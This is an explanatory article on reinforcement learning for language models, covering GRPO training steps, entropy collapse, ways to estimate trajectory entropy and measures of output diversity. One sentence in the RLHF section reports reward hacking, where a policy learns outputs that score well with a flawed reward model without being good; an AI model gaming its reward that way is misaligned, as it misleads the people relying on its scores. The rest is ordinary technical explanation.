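# Entropy of sampled trajectories and task success in reinforcement learning for language models

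## Reinforcement learning, sampled trajectories and the two things measured

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers use it late in training, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps. A common side effect is that the attempts become more alike as their success rate rises. In the first runs of *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the model's responses to some questions were nearly identical.

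There are therefore two things to measure in such a run. The first is success, usually the chance that a single attempt is right. The second is how varied the attempts are, for which the standard measure is entropy, or how unpredictable a random draw is. Both depend on how a language model produces text.

### A distribution over trajectories

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. One complete output is a trajectory, including any tool calls the model makes, such as running code or searching the web.

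The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a trajectory of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is its tokens before position $t$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The term comes from older reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

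A trajectory's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a trajectory with probability 0.36, while a thousand tokens at 0.99 each give one with probability of about 1 in 23,000. Even a model that assigns high probability to every token it samples will therefore almost never write the same long solution twice, so counting exact repeats is a poor way to tell whether its attempts have become alike.

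Two settings change how the sampling goes. The model's raw output at each position is a score $z_i$ for every token, and the temperature $T$ divides those scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its own distribution, unaltered. Lower values concentrate probability on the favourite, higher values spread it out. The second setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples from that set alone. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which behaves like this:

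| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens left at top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 3 |

The number of tokens kept also varies with the text. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "4" after "2 + 2 =", but may keep more than fifty foods after "I enjoy eating".

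Measurements of spread depend on these sampling settings as well as on the policy, so the same model can look varied or monotonous when the settings change. This matters when comparing measurements. The DAPO system, for example, scores its models at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.7, and a top-p of 0.7 would remove two of the four tokens in the toy vocabulary above.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the output is correct. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the policy samples a rollout group, which is the set of trajectories for one prompt in one training step. The group might have eight trajectories, as in a run at temperature 1.0 that *WildTrace* (2026) describes. The program gives each trajectory a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise.

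| Trajectory | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 64 | 404 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 6 | 17 × 25 − 25 = 425 − 25 | 400 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 10 × 24 + 7 × 24 = 240 + 158 | 398 | 0 | −0.375 |
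| 8 | 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 320 + 68 | 388 | 0 | −0.375 |

The last column holds the advantage, which is how much better a trajectory scored than a baseline. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the baseline is the group's average reward. Three of the eight trajectories are right, so the average is 0.375. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here would give +1.29 for right trajectories and −0.77 for wrong ones. This division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. For example, if only one trajectory in eight had been right, its advantage would be 2.65 instead of 0.875. The recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, omits the division to avoid this extra weighting.

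The next step is to update the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, reduces the update to the product of two factors: the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was, here the advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a trajectory more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, which is crude. Trajectory 2 goes wrong only at 17 × 4, yet the update also makes its good opening less likely, while trajectories 1 and 5 make that opening more likely again. Over thousands of groups, much of this noise averages out.

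The checker tests only the final number. Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 is a different method from rounding it up to 25, but both receive the same reward in the table.

After the update, the policy samples trajectories from new prompts, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle, the DAPO system draws 16 trajectories for each of 512 prompts, 8,192 in all. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) states that a typical budget allows 8 to 16.

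Some runs add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It grows when the policy favours outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability. *DeepSeekMath* used a small penalty. DAPO dropped it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes that omit it.

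### Where the step sits in a model's training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses much the same loop with a different scorer. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This suits tasks such as writing a tactful email, which no program can mark. But a reward model scores some responses wrongly, and with enough training the policy will produce outputs that score well without being good. This is the main reason for the KL penalty in RLHF, which is less necessary when the scorer is a program that compares 404 with 408.

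A model usually goes through other training stages before RLVR. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with no separate reward model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the open model Tülu 3 used roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 RLVR prompts. Other recipes order the stages differently. DeepSeek-R1 went through a large round of reinforcement learning, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning problems, then reinforcement learning again.

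SFT and DPO usually train on a fixed dataset, whereas in RLVR the policy generates its own training data, so it can't learn from outputs it has stopped producing. Because there are several training stages, a claim that reinforcement learning made a model less varied is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the comparison is with the base model, the SFT model or the DPO model.

### Entropy and pass@1

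Entropy is easiest to see with a coin. An outcome of probability $p$ carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$, and entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. A fair die has 2.58 bits. A die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time has 2.16 bits. If six comes up 95% of the time and each other face 1%, the entropy is 0.40 bits. In the toy vocabulary above, the entropy is 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5, 1.39 at temperature 1 and 1.78 at temperature 2, where the maximum is 2.

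Entropy alone cannot show how training is going, because it does not depend on which answers are correct. A die loaded towards six has the same entropy as a die loaded equally towards one. Similarly, a policy that always answers 408 and a policy that always answers 398 both have no uncertainty about their answers.

The other measurement, pass@1, is the probability that one sampled trajectory succeeds. The eight trajectories in the example give an estimate of 3/8, or 0.375, though a reliable estimate needs many more samples. When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the average reward on a prompt equals pass@1. Plain RLVR therefore raises pass@1 on its training prompts, but its objective has no term for variety.

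Entropy can also differ depending on whether one computes it for the next token, for whole trajectories or for final answers. A policy that always reaches 408, half the time using 20 + 4 and half using 25 − 1, has zero answer entropy but positive trajectory entropy, because it uses two methods.

### Why exploration matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy samples. Suppose a method solves a problem, but the policy tries it only once in a hundred attempts. About 92% of groups of eight attempts will not include the method, so it receives no reward in those groups. If the policy tries it once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups will not include it. Researchers call the search for such trajectories exploration. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in language models comes mainly from the randomness of token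 sampling.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard set of training problems, and for more than half the problems, no attempt was correct. In those cases all rewards are 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0, and GRPO's update for that problem is zero.

The same thing happens when every trajectory in a group is correct. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight answers will be correct in 43% of groups of eight. In the DAPO runs, the number of such prompts kept growing during training, so the training signal shrank as the policy improved. DAPO keeps sampling and discards any group whose trajectories all score the same. Adding this step raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 42% to 50%. *Olmo 3* filters in the same way. This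 can require many trajectories, though. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that at a 10% success rate, it takes about ten trajectories on average to see both a success and a failure. The same formula gives about a hundred at 1%. Discarding groups also doesn't help with the hardest problems, and *ExTra* (2026) argues that it removes the problems from which the policy could learn the most.

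The signal disappears when all the sampled trajectories get the same score. This happens often when a policy has lost its variety, because eight near-copies of one trajectory will generally share a score, but it also happens when eight very different trajectories all fail. More randomness does not necessarily improve exploration. When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus on hard problems, entropy rose sharply but the share of problems with at least one success hardly changed.

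### When users want variety

Variety can also matter after training has finished. Some users sample repeatedly, running the model many times on one problem and keeping whatever passes a test, which works well for programs and formal proofs. On competition mathematics, the best model of Qu and colleagues solved 58% of problems with a single attempt and 83% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The 25-point gap exists only because attempts at the same problem differ.

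Someone who asks for gift ideas or a riddle gains little from hearing the same answer again. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked several models for a metaphor about time and found that they defaulted to rivers. The paper sorts tasks into eight kinds, one of which calls for no variety. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so a model that varies its answer will sometimes be wrong. Questions such as how many divisors 196 has fall in between, because the method can vary but the answer should not. Jain and colleagues warn that a careless push for variety on questions about history could lead a model to misstate the facts.

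Suppose training on 17 × 24 continues until all eight trajectories split 24 into 20 and 4 and arrive at 408. The estimate of pass@1 has risen from 0.375 to 1, and the route through 25 no longer appears. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the product, but it may matter to someone who needs the second route on a harder problem, unless the model can still produce it when asked. For a trained model or a job that is still running, the practical questions are whether it gained success by losing diversity and whether that loss matters for the work people want from it.

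## Computing the entropy of sampled trajectories

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{5000}$ possible outputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is too many to sum over to compute the entropy. But the model gives the exact probability of any trajectory it samples, so a modest number of trajectories is enough to estimate the entropy of the whole distribution.

Work on language models mostly measures entropy in nats, which use the natural logarithm where bits use $\log_2$. One bit is 0.693 nats.

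### Token entropy, sequence entropy and the chain rule

Token entropy is the uncertainty of the next-token distribution at one position:

$$h_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, including the one that ends the output. Token entropy depends on the text so far, so two trajectories for the same prompt have different token entropies after they diverge.

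The policy entropy in RLVR papers is usually an average of $h_t$. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average it over the positions of each response and then over responses and prompts:

$$\bar{h} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right]$$

During GRPO training of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, this average started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

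Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories for one prompt:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

The chain rule links the two. Because a trajectory's probability is a product over its tokens, its surprise, $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, is the sum of its tokens' surprises. Sequence entropy is the average surprise of a trajectory, and therefore equals the average of that sum. Now fix a prefix $y_{<t}$ and average the surprise of the next token over all the tokens that could follow it. By definition, the result is $h_t$. Replacing each token's surprise with $h_t$ therefore leaves the overall average unchanged:

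$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right]$$

Take a policy whose first token is A or B with probability 0.5 each. A has only one continuation, while B has four equally likely ones. There are five possible trajectories, one with probability 0.5 and four with probability 0.125. Summing over them directly gives

$$H = 0.5 \ln 2 + 4 \times 0.125 \ln 8 = 0.347 + 1.040 = 1.386$$

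The chain rule gives the same answer. The first token contributes $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The second contributes nothing after A and $\ln 4 = 1.386$ after B, which averages to 0.693. The total of 1.386 nats is $\ln 4$, so this policy is as unpredictable as one that picks uniformly among four trajectories. In general, $e^H$ is the effective number of trajectories, and the exponential of the entropy per token is the effective number of choices per token.

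Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that the chain rule still holds when outputs vary in length. They treat a finished output as if the model kept emitting its end marker forever. Every output then has the same infinite length, and the extra tokens add no entropy because they are certain. The total includes the model's uncertainty about when to stop, as long as the end marker counts as one of the possible tokens.

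### Estimating entropy from samples

Both sides of the chain rule are averages over trajectories, so there are two ways to estimate sequence entropy:

1. For each prompt, sample several trajectories at temperature 1 without truncation, and let each run to its end marker.
2. For each trajectory, add up either the surprise of the tokens it contains or the token entropy at each of its positions.
3. Average these sums over the trajectories for the prompt.
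4. Average the results over prompts.

For an estimate of $\bar{h}$, divide each trajectory's sum by its length before averaging.

Summed surprise requires only the log-probability of each token the policy chose. Summed entropy requires the full next-token distribution at each position, which some sampling software does not return. Calculating the entropy adds little computation, because the model already scores the whole vocabulary to sample each token.

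Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true value over many samples. Summed entropy usually varies less from sample to sample, because at each position it averages over all possible tokens instead of using only the sampled one. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 tokens, each an independent choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is about 325 nats. Summed entropy equals this value for every trajectory, while summed surprise has a standard deviation of about 21 nats because some trajectories contain more of the unlikely tokens.

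Measurements on real models support this. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested the equivalent substitution for KL divergence on GPT-2, a small model they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 around a mean of 6.76. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies the method to the entropy of the next stretch of text and reports very stable estimates from two to four samples.

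*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the substitution can increase the variance. Amini and colleagues had offered a proof that it never does, in an earlier paper that shares two authors with this one. The two-token example shows why the proof fails in general if A's probability is changed to 0.2 and B's to 0.8, with the continuations unchanged.

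| Probability of A | Trajectory | Its probability | Summed surprise | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | through A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | each of four through B | 0.125 | 2.079 | 2.079 |
| 0.2 | through A | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | each of four through B | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.887 |

In the original example, the two methods give the same value for every trajectory. In the altered one, all five trajectories are equally likely, so summed surprise gives the correct entropy, $\ln 5 = 1.609$, from a single sample. Summed entropy gives either 0.500 or 1.887, depending on the trajectory, and is correct only on average. The unlikely first token has a large surprise, which is offset by the small surprise of the certain token that follows it. Summed entropy replaces the first token's surprise with its average, so the two no longer offset each other.

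This seems to be rare in practice. Re and colleagues tested the substitution on entropy, KL divergence and several related quantities, and it reduced the variance in every configuration. In the best case, it did as well as ordinary sampling with 17 times as many samples. They also describe a weighted combination of the two estimates that, with the best weight, is never worse than summed surprise alone. Summed entropy is a sensible default when the full distributions are available, and summed surprise is a valid fallback.

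Sampling more trajectories per prompt helps only up to a point, because prompts differ from one another. Cheng and colleagues split the error of the overall average into a part that shrinks as the number of prompts grows and a part that shrinks as the total number of trajectories grows. A thousand trajectories from each of five prompts give an excellent estimate for those prompts but a poor one for the task. Error bars should reflect the variation between prompts, so Cheng and colleagues compute theirs by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, each with all of its trajectories.

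### Why counting repeats fails

Counting how often each output appears, without using the model's probabilities, can work for a die of unknown bias but gives a poor estimate of entropy for long responses. If we sample 16 long responses, they will almost certainly all be different. Each then has an observed frequency of 1/16, so the estimated entropy is $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats, whether the true value is 30 nats or 300.

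No practical number of samples fixes this. An entropy estimate from counting $n$ samples is at most $\ln n$, so even 8,192 trajectories for a single prompt, as many as DAPO draws for a whole training step, would give at most 9.01 nats. Reaching 300 nats would take at least $e^{300}$ samples, or about $10^{130}$. Counting is useful only for outcomes that repeat, such as final answers.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the entropy of responses from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model using 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and the estimate rose each time. They conclude that small samples underestimate entropy because they miss the long tail of unlikely outputs. For counting, this follows from how the estimate is calculated. For summed surprise, the expected value is the same with 4 samples as with 64, but a few rare trajectories can account for a large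 share of the entropy. Most small samples then miss them and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional one includes them and gives an estimate that is far too high. It is worth checking whether an estimate changes when the number of samples doubles.

As an alternative, they use a single typical long output, arguing that the average surprise per token settles down over a long text. This can work for an entropy per token, but not for short outputs. In the original two-token example, one trajectory gives either 0.693 or 2.079, never the actual entropy of 1.386.

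### Totals, averages and length

Sequence entropy grows with length. A 1,000-token response at 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of 300 nats. If training shortens the response to 600 tokens at the same entropy per token, the total falls to 180 nats. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake the shorter response for a much more predictable policy.

Prompting alone can raise sequence entropy while barely changing the entropy per token. Cheng and colleagues measured a Llama base model on mathematics problems and found that putting five worked examples before each problem raised its sequence entropy from 458 to 2,413 nats. The effective number of choices per token rose only from 3.57 to 3.68. Judging by these figures, the average output grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,850. Base models given worked examples often continue past the answer, inventing further questions and answers.

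Dividing by length removes this effect but creates another. Suppose a policy with 300 nats spread over 1,000 tokens learns to restate the problem first, adding 500 tokens that are almost certain. The entropy per token falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although the policy has as many ways of solving the problem as before. The total measures uncertainty over whole trajectories, while the average measures uncertainty per token, so it is best to report both, along with the mean length.

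Papers do not always distinguish the entropy of a whole trajectory from the average entropy per token. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses entropy as a training reward, takes a trajectory-level formula from earlier work and divides it by response length. It still calls the result trajectory-level entropy, although it is now an average per token. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose measure counts only correct outputs, does not divide by length and notes that doing so would define a different quantity.

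There are also two ways to average entropy per token. One averages within each response and then across responses, so every response counts equally. The other pools all tokens, so long responses count for more. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes two kinds of essay equally often. Short essays have 2 words, each chosen from 100 options, and long essays have 10 words, each chosen from 2 options. Averaging within each essay first gives about 14 effective choices per word, while pooling the words gives about 4, because most words are in long essays.

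The gap between the pooled average and the average within responses can change during a reinforcement learning run. For example, if wrong answers tend to be long and uncertain, they dominate the pooled average, so it will fall more than the average within responses as the policy gives fewer wrong answers. Both averages are valid, but their curves are not comparable.

### Temperature and truncation

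In the four-token vocabulary of the previous section, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halved the entropy. Truncation also lowers it, and the figures below give the entropy in nats for the same vocabulary.

| Sampling settings | Probabilities used for the entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | full | 0.96 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | after truncation | 0.89 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | after truncation | 0.55 |
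| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | full | 0.73 |

The last row shows the result of an easy mistake, sampling from the truncated distribution but averaging the surprise under the full one. The result, 0.73, is not the entropy of either distribution. This mistake can occur whenever someone generates text with top-p 0.7, a common setting for evaluating mathematics models, and then computes log-probabilities with the unmodified policy.

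The right distribution for studying what users will see is the one they will sample from, including any truncation, while the full distribution at temperature 1 is right for studying how training changed the policy.

Truncation matters more for real vocabularies, which have tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Cheng and colleagues mainly used top-k sampling with $k = 100$, which keeps only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, and then repeated their experiments with $k = 5{,}000$. On mathematics, the larger $k$ raised the sequence entropy of the Llama base model from 458 to 830 nats. The instruction-tuned Gemma model stayed at 56.7 nats, presumably because it gave almost no probability to tokens outside its top 100. Truncation therefore affects some models much more than others, and it can distort a comparison between them in either direction. The instruction-tuned Llama model had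 76% less sequence entropy than the base model with $k = 100$, but 58% less with $k = 5{,}000$.

A cap on response length is another kind of truncation, because the sum leaves out the entropy that tokens past the cap would have added. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, Cheng and colleagues cut off at most 4.3% of responses for any model and task, and usually under 1%. The share could be much higher for reasoning models that write long responses.

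### Prompts and log-probabilities

Entropy also depends on the prompts. The Llama base model had 3.57 effective choices per token on mathematics and 7.40 on stories. Training curves normally show entropy on the training prompts, because training already samples those trajectories. But the policy has trained on these prompts, perhaps several times, so it may be more certain about them than about new ones. Claims about the model in general therefore require held-out prompts, and checkpoints must be compared on the same prompts.

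Filtering can unintentionally change the set of prompts used to compute entropy. If a system such as DAPO computes entropy after discarding the groups whose trajectories all score the same, the average covers only problems of intermediate difficulty, and this set of problems will change as the policy improves.

In many training systems, the log-probabilities can come from either the sampler, the program that generates text, or the trainer, the program that computes updates. Small numerical differences between the two programs lead to slightly different probabilities for the same token. The sampler may also return probabilities computed after applying temperature and truncation, while the trainer typically starts from the raw scores.

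The two programs can also hold different versions of the policy. In the GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues, the trainer made eight updates from each batch of trajectories, so by the last update the policy differed from the one that had generated them. Averaging the new policy's negative log-probabilities over the old policy's samples does not give the entropy of either policy. Amini and colleagues describe a standard correction for KL divergence that also works here, which is to weight each trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights can vary enormously over long trajectories. It is simpler to compute the entropy before the first update, or to draw fresh samples from a saved checkpoint.

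### What fine-tuning did to entropy in one large comparison

A May 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues shows how much these choices can affect a conclusion. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, sampling 100 trajectories for each of 100 prompts per task. Instruction tuning can combine several stages of training, so the results reflect fine-tuning as a whole, not reinforcement learning alone.

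The effective number of choices per token, computed with tokens pooled, fell by between 4% and 80% in all 12 combinations of model and task. Sequence entropy fell in 10 of the 12. It rose for stories in the other two, by 2% in Qwen (within the margin of error) and by 29% in Gemma.

Gemma's total entropy for stories rose because its stories got longer. Its effective choices per token fell from 7.98 to 2.22, but the figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120. The base models often did not write a story. Asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, the Qwen base model wrote one introductory sentence and stopped. The increase also depended on the settings. With $k = 5{,}000$, Gemma's rise shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points, and Qwen's became a fall of 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, total entropy fell in all 12 combinations.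 The results therefore firmly support a decline in entropy per token, but not a rise in total entropy for stories.

The study's main claim concerns the correlation between a trajectory's length and its entropy per token, which Cheng and colleagues computed for each prompt. In base models the correlation was mostly negative, meaning that longer outputs were more predictable per token. Fine-tuning raised it in 11 of 12 combinations (from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen on coding), and in 9 of 12 when the prompt included worked examples. Cheng and colleagues interpret the increase as longer outputs staying informative instead of becoming redundant. This is generous, because entropy measures only how unpredictable the tokens are. A long answer in which the model is guessing also has high entropy per token, and they did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether people preferred them.

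They then asked whether entropy per token predicts semantic diversity, which they measured by using a separate model to turn each output into a vector representing its content and averaging the distances between the vectors for one prompt. After adjusting for task and length, higher entropy was associated with greater semantic diversity in both kinds of model, but the slope was 2.9 times as steep in the fine-tuned ones (2.01 against 0.69, on a logit scale). The slope was also steeper with other embedding models and with $k = 5{,}000$. At the same entropy and length, the fine-tuned models had lower baseline semantic diversity.

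Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models convert uncertainty into variety more efficiently. But the fine-tuned models mostly had much lower entropy than the base models, and the distance between vectors cannot grow without limit. If diversity rises quickly at low entropy and then levels off in any model, fine-tuned models would have a steeper slope just because their entropy is lower. Either way, the same change in token entropy can correspond to quite different changes in the variety of content, so a drop of 0.1 nats per token is weak evidence by itself of how many ideas a model has lost.

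### What to state with an entropy figure

Two entropy figures are comparable only if they agree on the following, or if the differences are known and small:

- **Quantity:** total or per token, in nats or bits, and for a per-token figure, whether the average is within responses or over all tokens.
- **Length:** the mean response length, the cap, and the share of responses that reached it.
- **Sampling:** temperature, top-p and top-k, and whether the probabilities come from before or after these settings.
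- **Prompts:** which ones, how many, in what format, whether the model trained on them, and any filtering.
- **Estimate:** summed surprise or summed entropy, the number of samples per prompt, and error bars that account for differences between prompts.
- **Source of the log-probabilities:** sampler or trainer, and which checkpoint.

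## Deciding when two trajectories count as different

Sequence entropy treats two trajectories as different if they differ in even one token. Writing "20 × 17" instead of "17 × 20" makes a new trajectory, just as using an unrelated method does. Measuring variety in something other than wording requires choosing a rule for which trajectories count as the same.

Such a rule sorts trajectories into groups, and sequence entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

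$$H(\text{trajectory}) = H(\text{group}) + H(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{group})$$

The first part is the uncertainty about which group a trajectory falls in, and the second is the average uncertainty within a group. Suppose a policy has a sequence entropy of 300 nats and uses three methods equally often. The choice of method accounts for $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats, and how the method is written out accounts for the other 298.9. If training removed two of the methods and changed nothing else, sequence entropy would fall by 0.4%.

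Some measures produce groups. Others only give a distance between two trajectories, which one then averages over all pairs in a set.

### Wording

The finest measures compare n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If $G_n(a)$ is the collection of n-grams in text $a$, counting repeats, the n-gram distance between two texts is

$$d_n(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|G_n(a) \cap G_n(b)|}{|G_n(a) \cup G_n(b)|}$$

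Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how far a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. It takes each of the $N$ outputs in a set $S$ as the text, uses the others as references, and averages:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(y_i, S \setminus \{y_i\})$$

A high value means the outputs are alike, so papers often report one minus self-BLEU.

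A third option, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number of n-grams. Long texts reuse phrases, so this ratio tends to fall as responses get longer, which makes scores hard to compare when training changes response length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct, which divides the number of different n-grams by $V(1-(1-1/V)^{M})$, the average number of different n-grams in $M$ random draws from $V$ possible ones.

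All of these measures take very little compute because they need no second model. They typically err by counting rewording as variety. Even shuffling the words of a sentence can raise the score, and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable measure should not reward shuffling.

### Meaning

The diversity of wording and the diversity of meaning can change independently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the Olmo 3 models' outputs stayed varied in wording but became less varied in meaning.

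Embedding distance, which Cheng and colleagues used to measure semantic diversity, is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$ that an embedding model gives two texts:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\|e_a\|\,\|e_b\|}$$

This takes one pass of the embedding model per output. However, averaging over pairs makes the measure less sensitive to additional groups of outputs as the number of groups grows. For a large set divided equally among $m$ unrelated groups, the mean distance is about $1 - 1/m$, or 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

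Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid this by computing an effective number of different outputs. They put the similarities between all $n$ outputs in a matrix $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Four outputs, two identical and the rest unrelated, score 2.83. The computation grows with the cube of $n$ but is trivial for 16 trajectories, and a faster method exists for large sets of embeddings.

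The Vendi score is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. An embedding model may place all solutions to the same problem close together because they share a topic. If every pair among four solutions has a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1.42, even if each solution uses a different method.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than the Vendi score on all three. Graph entropy, which is computed from a graph of the embeddings, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, against 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean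 pairwise distance tracked evenness poorly with one embedding model and well with another. This ranking of measures may not carry over to rollout groups, because sixteen long solutions to one problem are very different from thousands of sentences on various topics.

Semantic entropy sorts outputs into groups by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each one follows from the other, given the question. A classifier checks both directions. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. The entropy is then

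$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c), \qquad p(c) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers lowers it to 0.33.

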